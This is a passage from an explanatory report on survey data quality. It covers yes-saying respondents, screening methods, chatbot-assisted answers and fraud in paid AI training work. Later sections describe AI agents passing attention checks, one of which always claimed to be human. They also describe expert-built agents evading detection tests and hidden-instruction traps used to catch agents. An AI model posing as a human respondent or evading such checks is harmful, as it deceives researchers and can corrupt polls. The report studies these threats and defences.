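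The July zero partly reflects the researchers' decision to also class people as problematic if they took back their answer. Of the 55 people who reported swallowing or gargling a cleaning product, the ordinary checks caught 43. That left 12 among the 473 people who had passed, or 2.5%. When asked in a follow-up question whether they had meant it, only three of the 12 said yes, and two of those said it had been an accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old, to have four children and to weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

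The ordinary checks brought the estimate down from 8% to 2.5%, and asking again eliminated the rest. A leading question might persuade a few embarrassed people to retract a true answer. But nobody in the survey gave a believable description of drinking a cleaning product to prevent COVID-19, whereas people did describe some of the other practices clearly. One person who reported drinking soapy water was remembering a childhood punishment for swearing. Several of the researchers worked for CloudResearch, but the details of those 12 people are persuasive regardless.

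Screening did not eliminate reports of the less unusual practices. *Uncovering How Low-Quality Respondents Inflated a CDC COVID-19 Report* describes a separate CloudResearch survey of more than 2,500 people, in which screening reduced the share who reported any risky practice from the CDC's 39% to 20%. Some of the remaining reports may be misunderstandings, since Litman and colleagues found that some attentive people counted ordinary soap as a household cleaner.

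Yes-saying also makes unrelated things appear to go together, because someone who says yes to every question will report both a risky practice and a health problem. In the CDC survey, 39% of people who reported a risky practice also reported a health problem that they blamed on cleaning products, compared with 16% of the others. Yes-saying could produce this gap, which looks like evidence that the practices were hurting people. In the June sample collected by Litman and colleagues, risky practices explained 27% of the variation in the number of symptoms among problematic respondents, but only 3.5% among everyone else.

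### Three ways of screening respondents

In August 2026, Pew published a test by Mercer of three screening methods. He used a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from 14 to 19 November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. CloudResearch supplied the respondents from Cint's Lucid marketplace. Pew let everyone finish the survey, including people a screening system would normally have turned away, so Mercer could compare the methods on the same data. He weighted the respondents who remained after each method to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, education and race.

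The trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had invented, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government railway agency that closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, though the United States built only two. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of the four questions.

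Sentry, CloudResearch's screening system, flagged 5,369 people, or nearly half the sample. Its questions caught far more of them than its technical checks did. Of those flagged, 70% had given a bad typed answer and 47% had shown a habit of saying yes, while 10% had a duplicate IP address, 7% failed a check for fraudulent behaviour and 1% failed some other technical check.

The third method was to match respondents to a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters. At the end of the survey, Pew asked people for their name and home address. About 49% agreed, and Pew found 73% of those in the database. Keeping only the matches removed 64% of the sample and left 3,977 people.

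| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents left | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic typed answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average first-option effect, all adults | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Average first-option effect, ages 18 to 29 | 11 points | 4 points | 6 points | 15 points |
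| Presidential vote | Tie | Harris by 3 | Harris by 6 | Harris by 7 |

Many of the 15 yes/no questions were about uncommon things, so almost no honest person would say yes to 10 of them. Mercer compares the unscreened figure of 7% with an earlier Pew study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023). In that study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, while only 1% to 2% of respondents in the randomly drawn panels did.

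The first-option effect measures how much more often people choose an answer when it is listed first. Pew asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally, and showed the two answers in random order. 43% chose "should not be allowed" when it came first and 34% when it came second, an effect of nine points. If a share f of respondents always choose the first answer, and a share p of the rest choose "should not be allowed" regardless of order, the two results are (1 - f)p + f and (1 - f)p, which differ by f. On that simple assumption, about 9% of the sample chose the first answer because of its position.

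The results for yes-saying probably overstate how well trap questions and Sentry work. Both methods remove people for saying yes too readily, so they were bound to reduce yes-saying, even though Mercer left the trap questions themselves out of the count. The first-option effect is a fairer test. Trap questions removed a little over half of that effect and Sentry a little under half, so plenty of people who answer no to the space station question still choose whichever option comes first.

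Sentry achieved this by removing nearly three times as many people as the trap questions did. That suggests it discarded a good many sincere respondents, but Mercer cannot say how many because there was no way to tell who was honest. Sentry, which had already tested respondents with a typed question of its own, did somewhat better on typed answers. Of the respondents it kept, 80% wrote something relevant, compared with 74% of those who remained after the trap questions.

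### Why the identity check made the data worse

Matching respondents to a voter file raised the share of yes-sayers from 7% to 12%, and to 25% among people who said they were under 30. Yet the method seems like the strictest of the three, because a respondent has to supply a real name and address that match official records.

Most of the damage from matching happened before Pew looked anyone up, because it excluded everyone who refused to give their name and address. These people were some of the best respondents in the survey. Only 3% of them had said yes to at least 10 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed, and they showed a first-option effect of only two points on the immigration question. Many honest people don't want to give a stranger their home address for a small reward.

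The wording of the request may have made this worse. It was a yes/no question with "Yes" listed first, so anyone who says yes to everything or always clicks the first answer would agree to it.

The lookup hardly helped to catch the impostors. Yes-sayers made up 12% of the respondents who agreed to give their details and 12% of those who were then matched to a voter. Many bogus respondents had evidently supplied a name, address, age and sex that matched a real voter, though Mercer notes that the details may not have been their own. Honest people who weren't registered to vote could also fail the test. This matters less to political campaigns, the method's main users, because they mostly want to hear from registered voters.

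A filter lowers the contamination rate only if it removes a larger share of the bogus respondents than of the sincere ones. A rough calculation from Mercer's percentages and the size of each group suggests that matching removed about 40% of the yes-sayers and 66% of everyone else, while the trap questions removed more than 80% of the yes-sayers and about 12% of everyone else. Identity checks on rating platforms could also raise the contamination rate if careful workers are the most reluctant to hand over documents.

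### Why cleaner data missed the election result

Before screening, the survey had Trump and Harris tied at 48% each, close to the actual result, which Trump won by about two points. Every screening method made this estimate less accurate. Trap questions produced a three-point lead for Harris, Sentry a six-point lead and voter-file matching a seven-point lead.

Mercer attributes this to two errors that had cancelled each other out. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the sincere respondents, and weighting did not correct for it. Bogus respondents leaned heavily towards Trump, who led by 30 points among people who said yes to at least 10 questions and by 29 among those who gave problematic typed answers. The survey showed the two candidates in random order, so picking the top name cannot explain Trump's lead in these groups.

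The formula for a contaminated estimate works for leads as well as for percentages. Suppose that 10% of voters in a sample are bogus and favour Trump by 30 points, while the other 90% favour Harris by 3.3 points. Harris's combined lead is 0.9 × 3.3 - 0.1 × 30, which is about zero. Removing the bogus respondents leaves Harris ahead by 3.3 points, which is further from the true result even though the filter removed the right people.

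Bogus respondents do not always favour Republicans. When Mercer and Lau asked about the 2020 election, the yes-sayers in three opt-in samples claimed to have voted for Joe Biden over Trump, by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks it plausible that many of them name whoever won. Two elections are limited evidence, but the explanation also fits the way these respondents look for the most agreeable answer to other questions.

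This account fits the trap questions and Sentry better than it fits the voter file. Matching left a higher share of yes-sayers in the sample, which should have moved the result towards Trump. If the remaining yes-sayers still favoured him by 30 points, everyone else in the matched sample must have favoured Harris by about 12. Matching probably also changed the mix of sincere respondents, because those who were registered and willing to share an address were more Democratic than the rest.

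The question about whether people had voted shows the same problem in a simpler form. Among those who said they were registered, 84% claimed to have voted, compared with a more reliable estimate of 77%. Trap questions and Sentry each raised the figure to 87%. Pew had not shuffled the answers, and "definitely voted" came last, so people who clicked near the top had been lowering a figure that was already too high.

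Similarly, in the 2019 data, removing the bogus respondents from the crowdsourced sample lowered Trump's approval rating from 35% to 31%, when most national polls had it close to 40%. Pew Research Center points out that the unweighted sample was young, educated and liberal, so the bogus answers had been hiding part of its liberal lean.

A pollster who judged these filters by the election result would therefore choose no filter. The first-option effect and the trap questions are better tests of a filter, because the right answer does not depend on who is in the sample. Sincere respondents of either party should say they have not been to the space station, and shuffling the answers should not change their choices. A pollster also could not count on the two errors cancelling out again. If a sample with the same Democratic lean had answered questions about the 2020 election, the yes-sayers' preference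 for Biden would have made the error larger.

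## Survey answers written by AI

Many of the bogus respondents in Pew's surveys could be identified because they typed irrelevant answers or claimed to have visited the space station. Chatbots rarely make either mistake, whether they help a person with a few answers or complete the whole survey as agents. A study that counts only one of these uses may miss the other.

### Early estimates and attempts at prevention

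For *Crowd workers widely use LLMs for text production* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers summarise abstracts, a task well suited to chatbots. They used keystroke data and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They said it was unclear whether this would hold for tasks less suited to chatbots.

The team then tried to prevent chatbot use. In experiments published in 2025, they asked workers not to use chatbots, blocked copying and pasting, and displayed the text as an image. These measures reduced chatbot use but did not end it, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) notes that up to 24% of workers still used a chatbot after being asked not to. The experiments showed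 that many workers will use a chatbot when a task makes it tempting, but they did not measure how often workers do so in ordinary surveys.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran something closer to an ordinary survey, asking 250 Americans recruited on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. Their software logged what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use if someone both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted at the end to using AI. On the basic five-minute survey, this rule flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%).

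The flagged answers had a recognisable style. When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, most often Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 respondents named a scientist, and that group more often named a relative, a friend or a performer. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, the flagged answers were longer (a median of 31 words against 12) and covered more themes, but were more alike. Only 11% included a request to delete the data, compared with 30% of the other answers.

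Some of the differences between the flagged respondents and the others may come from the platforms. Of the 46 flagged respondents, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing the two sites. The flagged respondents' fondness for Turing looks like a chatbot's, but they were also more comfortable with drones filming them in their bedrooms, which careless clicking could explain just as well as AI use.

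The results of a multiple-choice comprehension question support the second explanation. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of flagged respondents did, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers suspect that flagged respondents used a chatbot for the questions that required writing and clicked through the rest themselves. If so, a pasted essay is also a reason to doubt the same person's ratings and choices, even though no AI produced them.

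Xu and Malkin's attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When they asked Prolific respondents to promise not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, which could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to backfire. At least 27.5% of respondents may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave junk answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% left no keystroke record, perhaps because they had disabled the tracking script. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to allow pasting and monitor it.

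### What people's ChatGPT histories showed

All of these estimates are inferred from traces of chatbot use in the survey. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) looked at the conversations with the chatbot instead.

In the summer of 2026, the researchers invited 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and who had donated their chat histories to an earlier study, to upload their Prolific records too. The workers weren't told that they were invited because of the earlier donation. Of the 425 who agreed, 408 had usable records. Together they had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

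The researchers checked whether each worker had sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing a submission. Workers had done so in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%. The researchers then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had answered, or materially helped to answer, any of the study's questions in those exchanges. The model identified such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. The lead author coded 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand, and his labels matched the model's on 88. Even if the model missed many cases, the rate of ChatGPT help during the task could not have exceeded 1.76%.

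Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, compared with about seven for each of the other workers. Without those 21 people, the overall rate of ChatGPT use would have been 0.40%. The published percentages imply that even they used it on only about one in 18 of their submissions on average.

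Much of the help was brief. Of the assisted submissions, 40% contained a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. The share of individual answers that came from ChatGPT was therefore probably well below 1%. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference, so people did not use it only for factual questions or long essays.

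Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in AI assistance over the three years, although ChatGPT became far more popular. Assistance was more likely when a study paid more or took longer, and among people who used ChatGPT heavily outside studies.

The true rate among these workers is probably higher than the estimate, because about three-quarters of them also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers had no records from those services. Even if assistance from other chatbots had been twice as common as assistance from ChatGPT, the total would be about 3%. The choice of sample pushes the estimate up, because all of these workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with only about 63% of a broader Prolific sample.

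It is harder to judge how much it matters that everyone had volunteered twice. Someone who cheats regularly has a reason not to hand over both sets of records. The workers who refused the second request had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show that they had used it on surveys equally often. The researchers also could not see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote. Prolific is one of the better platforms, so the 1% is not a sound estimate for a survey marketplace.

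### Why other estimates reach 35%

Sehgal and colleagues cite published estimates of AI assistance that range from 0% to 35%. Many of the high figures are the share of people who have ever used a chatbot, not the share of answers that came from one. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which about a third said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions, but fewer than 10% did so very frequently. A person who used ChatGPT for one survey in a thousand would be included in that third but would add very little to the share of submissions written with AI help.

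People's answers about their own chatbot use are also unreliable. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Some lists included the statement about AI, so the difference in the average count estimates the share of people it applied to, which was 14.2%. If 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, the true figure would be at least 43%. The workers with linked records were unusually experienced, averaging over 1,700 submissions each, which may explain part of the gap. Some respondents may also have forgotten using AI once years ago.

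AI use also depends on the type of task. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work, whereas most surveys consist largely of clicking.

Some estimates rely on loose evidence. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants had copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Their 2025 preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, referred to "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but the published article calls these responses only potential cases. In the main study, which blocked pasting, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 31% of their responses, but their stricter rule flagged only 23% of them.

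Software that judges the text alone can be much worse. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked four OpenAI models which open-ended answers in seven surveys were AI-generated. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so nearly every answer flagged in them must have been a false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 6% of these old answers on average, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o each flagged more than 40%. Among 198 answers from a 2024 Prolific survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 18% and GPT-4 flagged 62%. They also compared the answers with text that chatbots had written in advance for the same questions. At the strictest setting, with plain prompts, this method flagged none of the same 198 answers.

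These were old models, and a newer detector may do better. But even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when real cases are rare. If c is the share of answers that AI wrote, s the share of those that a detector catches, and f the share of human answers that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = cs + (1 - c)f

Suppose AI wrote 10 of 1,000 survey answers, and a detector flags all 10 but also flags 6% of the human answers, or about 59. The researcher would then estimate that AI wrote 6.9% of the answers, when the true rate is 1%. Removing every flagged answer would discard about six human answers for every AI answer.

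### What happens to the assisted answers

Researchers on Prolific approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the rest. Sehgal and colleagues also found 60 assisted submissions, with a payment decision on record, where the visible instructions had explicitly prohibited AI, and researchers approved all 60. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 5%, but workers who broke the rule evidently ran little risk of losing their pay. As on Mechanical Turk, a good approval record is weak evidence of the quality of someone's work.

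Prolific's check for AI-written text, released in May 2025 and described in *Authenticity checks*, could not have caught many of the AI-assisted submissions. Researchers can add it only to open-ended questions, and 53% of those submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. A preference label is also a choice, so a text detector would not catch a rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker from many studies, since a few people account for most of the problem.

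How AI-assisted answers affect a study's results depends on what the study measures. In an experiment, they can act much like random clicking. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, by Asher and colleagues (2026), who had analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants. When 10% of participants in the simulation used AI assistance, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrank to 0.36. The same drop would occur if the experiment had no effect on the assisted participants, because 0.9 × 0.40 is 0.36.

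AI assistance can also push an estimate in one direction. In a 2026 letter to the journal PNAS, Westwood and Frederick projected that a 4.4% rate of assistance would raise an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. If their projection follows the formula for a contaminated percentage, c(q - p), it implies a gap of about 52 points between the assisted answers and the others. At a 1% rate, the same gap would produce an error of about half a point. That is small compared with the errors Pew found from human yes-sayers, but it could matter in a study of something rare.

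### An AI agent that passed the checks

With an AI agent, a respondent doesn't even have to copy and paste. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested how well his own agent could pass for a human respondent. He gave it each of 20 attention checks from published research 300 times. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

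The agent never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so trap questions like Pew's would not have caught it. Some researchers instead use tasks that are easy for a chatbot but too hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The agent attempted only 2.3% of these tasks. When asked whether it was human or AI, it always said it was human.

The AI was less convincing elsewhere. It named the right state capital about 75% of the time, which Westwood considers unrealistically good for a typical respondent. On one of three personality questionnaires, its answers fell short of the usual standard for consistency because it refused to endorse some of the more antisocial statements. A researcher who looked at hundreds of its answers together might notice such patterns, even if each one seemed plausible.

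Westwood was also concerned about deliberate manipulation. He analysed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that it would take between 10 and 52 fake respondents, or roughly 0.6% to 3.3% of an average sample, to change which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small because the race was close and all the fake respondents favoured the same candidate.

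Other researchers have since obtained similar results with much smaller models. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, tested three free models that can run on a single well-equipped computer. All three passed the attention checks in the researchers' test survey in every run.

Ordinary commercial agents have been less useful for cheating. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their drone survey to three companies' browser agents, 90 times each. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 attempts, but it refused all 30 in which the survey asked respondents not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 28. When the survey asked about AI use, Claude correctly named itself in 33 of its 35 completed surveys, and Perplexity's agent reported using AI in 27 of its 28. Telling the agents to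 avoid detection made them less likely to finish. A casual cheat with an off-the-shelf agent would therefore have had a much harder time than Westwood did, although a more determined one could switch to a more compliant tool.

### One survey or a managed panel

In February 2026, five survey researchers argued in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), sent to PNAS, that Westwood and others had conflated three ways of using AI to answer surveys. A person can use a chatbot for some of the answers, a person can give an agent a link and let it complete one survey, or an agent can stay on a panel and take survey after survey under the same identity with no human involvement. The researchers said Westwood had demonstrated the second, but his warnings depended on the third.

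The difference matters because a panel can observe much more than one set of answers. Prolific and CloudResearch keep a history of each account, examine device and connection data, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They might still detect an agent over 50 surveys even if it passes every attention check. Westwood did not test this, and he acknowledged that an attacker would need accounts and would have to get the panel to select them for the poll.

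Still, a real person could pass the identity check and then let an agent answer the surveys, much as some Americans rented out their Mechanical Turk accounts. The need for a willing account holder each time would limit the scale, but a few dozen fake respondents might be enough to swing a close poll.

In their reply, Rothschild and colleagues also criticised Westwood and Frederick, who had examined typing speed and pasting on one platform and presented the results as evidence of real contamination. They objected that Westwood and Frederick had not disclosed the questionnaire or their sampling and analysis methods, and that nothing indicated the pair had first used the known ways of discouraging chatbot use. The second objection is fair if the aim is to predict what a careful researcher would get, but many researchers take no such precautions. A more basic problem is that pasting mostly reveals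 people who use chatbots, so even if the 4.4% figure was exactly right, it would not show that any agents were present.

Another piece of evidence for agents proved inconclusive. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested, based on response-time patterns, that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that the patterns could not establish that bots were present, but they still considered such studies vulnerable.

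The critics have an interest in the outcome. One of the five, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it. They disclose both ties. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves afterward. They also complain that nobody can check Westwood's results because he withheld his code. That is a real drawback, though publishing the code would have given survey cheats a working tool.

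### Counting agents on real platforms

Gordon, Rothschild and five others recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and ran an automated check for AI agents (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, 2026). The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform.

Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Gordon says in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents in a pilot test and none of the 124 completed by people. With a test of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be a little over 2%, so the 1% found on most platforms may include no agents. Westwood, who declined to join the study, objects that outsiders cannot verify it because Prolific has not released the detector to them. Readers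 can't inspect the tool that either side asks them to trust.

The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI agents that the team tested on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the detector had mostly caught scripted bots. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, goes further in *AI agent debate* (2026) and calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms that researchers use. But responses from an agent that got past the detector would not be among those flagged, so the poor quality of the flagged responses cannot show that better agents were absent.

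More independent evidence came in October 2026 from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 candidate tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Only five were useful. The agents usually passed some of the others, and people often failed the rest. The five useful tests checked how respondents typed and interacted with the page, whether they followed hidden instructions that a person would not see, and whether they showed knowledge that few people have. The researchers then used these five tests on seven platforms.

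| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

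These figures are upper estimates of the number of agents that such tests can detect. The typing test also responds to suspicious pasting, so a person who copied answers from ChatGPT could fail it. The people tested in person had little opportunity to do that because research assistants were nearby. Prolific's 6.0% did not differ reliably from the in-person group's 2.4%.

Mechanical Turk had the highest rate in both studies, but it was 11% to 16% in Gordon and colleagues' study and 41% in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that the first study looked for automation, while the second also caught people who behaved like machines. Xu and Malkin's 84% fits this pattern, since they looked for pasted text and included anyone who said they had used AI. Small samples and differences in how the studies recruited workers may also explain some of the gap. Rates on Clickworker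 and Qualtrics were much lower than on Mechanical Turk, but still well above the in-person rate.

Agents could have gone undetected in this study too. To estimate how likely that was, the researchers asked independent experts to build agents that could pass the tests. Six agents came from experts who had not seen the survey, and the tests caught all six. A seventh expert, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that passed every test it attempted. However, it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid only $1. This is fairly good evidence that undetected agents were rare at the time, provided that cheats did not know the tests in advance.

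In both studies, ordinary human behaviour explains much of the poor data. Gordon and colleagues found that the differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. Panels that recruit and manage their own respondents did best, and marketplaces did worst. These panels charged more, but they cost the least per answer of acceptable quality.

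### Cheaper agents

The cost of running an agent has fallen far below $6. In early 2026, Rilla and three colleagues had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each, and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific, who were paid £0.75 each. They report in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) that the commercial set-ups cost between about 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Three agents ran entirely on the researchers' own computer and cost only the hardware and electricity.

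All nine agents failed at least one check, but they failed different ones. The content of open-ended answers was the best way to tell agents from people. The agents running on the researchers' own computer wrote the least human-like text, although their timing was closer to real people's than that of the larger commercial agents. Nobody in this study had tuned an agent to pass these checks, so the results don't show what a determined cheat could achieve at the same price.

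A simple calculation shows why the price matters. If a survey pays w, an agent costs k to run, and researchers refuse to pay for a share d of its attempts, the average profit per attempt is

(1 - d)w - k

If each attempt costs $6.23 and pays $1, the cheat loses money even if nobody notices. If running the agent costs 4 cents per attempt, the cheat makes money unless researchers refuse payment for more than 96% of attempts.

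Researchers refuse far fewer than 96% of AI-written submissions, judging by how Prolific's customers treated the assisted ones. As agents get cheaper, refusing to pay for single surveys will therefore deter cheats less, and much will depend on whether a failed check can get the cheat's account closed. Closing an account takes away all its future earnings, and opening another requires a new identity. This gives platforms that verify their members an advantage over marketplaces that accept anyone.

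The field counts may also soon be out of date. Sehgal and colleagues' records end in February 2026, and the agents Rilla and colleagues tested date from the same winter. Gordon, who thinks agents are a minor problem for now, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

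## Fraud and chatbot use in paid AI training work

Survey researchers and AI developers have often hired the same people. When Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's assistant in 2022, Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data, and freelancers from the hiring site Upwork supplied the rest. Academics still use survey sites for AI work. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers in language technology and related fields, 100 of whom had paid online workers for written answers. Fifty-eight of those 100 had used the workers to evaluate a model's outputs, and 38 had used them to help train a model. They hired mostly on Prolific and Mechanical Turk.

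### Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers

Bai and colleagues invited Americans who held the "master" qualification, which Amazon gave to workers with a good record. They also tried foreign workers and workers without the qualification. The quality of these workers' output seemed considerably lower, though Bai and colleagues judged it only by spot-checks.

About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers vetted only them. They read the workers' side of the conversations and kept workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, guessing that good writers would also judge the model's replies well. They did not filter workers by the quality of their choices. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one. The chosen workers could also reach the researchers on Slack. When workers pointed out that one type of model responded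 more slowly, which cut into their earnings, the researchers raised the pay.

Reading the conversations would have exposed anyone who typed nonsense, and nobody could yet use ChatGPT to write their messages, because OpenAI did not release it until that November. But the researchers would have missed someone who wrote lively messages and always clicked the first reply. Such a worker could do far more damage than one bogus survey respondent. If 20 people produce 80% of the labels, each produces 4% on average, so one careless worker among them adds about four percentage points to the contamination rate.

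The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of replies and found 63% agreement, where chance would have given 50%. They called this poor, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. Some of the disagreement was probably honest, but even sincere workers probably made some bad choices. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, presumably because they hadn't tried the links.

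### Scale AI's Bulba programme

By 2023, workers could have a chatbot do their writing. Scale AI was then supplying contractors to train Google's chatbot Bard through a programme called "Bulba Experts". The American business magazine Inc. later obtained internal documents about the programme covering March 2023 to April 2024.

According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe large amounts of spam, which they define as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The "thought processes" are presumably the reasoning that workers had to write out to support their answers. Google wanted experts, and some projects required particular degrees, but a former manager who reviewed and approved work told Inc. that nobody verified them. The manager also said that another team had once "dumped 800 spammers"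 into the group. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because Scale had too few people to catch them, and that some who were caught came back using VPNs. In ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a blog post that quotes the Inc. article, a former contributor recalls that the programme had "no authentication at the beginning".

Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This shut out honest workers there, while dishonest ones could get around it with a VPN, as workers had done on Mechanical Turk. Scale also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting chatbot text, but such tools can wrongly flag a lot of human writing.

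Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, said Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". His claim about the safeguards could be true even if the former workers are right. Suppose workers submit 10,000 items, of which 1,500 are spam, and reviewers remove 1,200 of those along with 300 honest items. Spam makes up 15% of the submissions but only 3.5% of what reaches the customer (300 of 8,500 items). Payment for an item doesn't show that it reached a customer, because Scale could have paid for it and deleted it later.

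However, safeguards can remove only the bad work that reviewers recognise. Reviewers can easily spot gibberish, but they will have more trouble with a false statement about chemistry from someone posing as a chemist, especially if they aren't chemists themselves. The reporting on the documents doesn't include the share of work that was bad, either before or after Scale's checks. It also doesn't establish that any spam was used to train Bard; Inc. only asked whether it was. Nothing in the reporting supports Landymore's speculation that spam could explain the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries.

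### Contractors dismissed for using AI

By 2026, vendors had strict rules against using chatbots, and contractors were still breaking them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the technology news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two of the contractors said people had been fired for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". The projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to one of the documents.

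*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which contractors read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, so a contractor who uses ChatGPT to do the rating is asking it to recognise a fault that OpenAI hired people to correct.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detectors as unreliable and tell them to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers must not reveal why they suspect someone, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

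All of these signs except speed appear only in the written parts of the task, so reviewers could easily miss a contractor who uses a chatbot only to choose between replies. But someone who compares the replies carefully and then has a chatbot write up the reasons could lose the job, even though the preference label reflected their own judgment.

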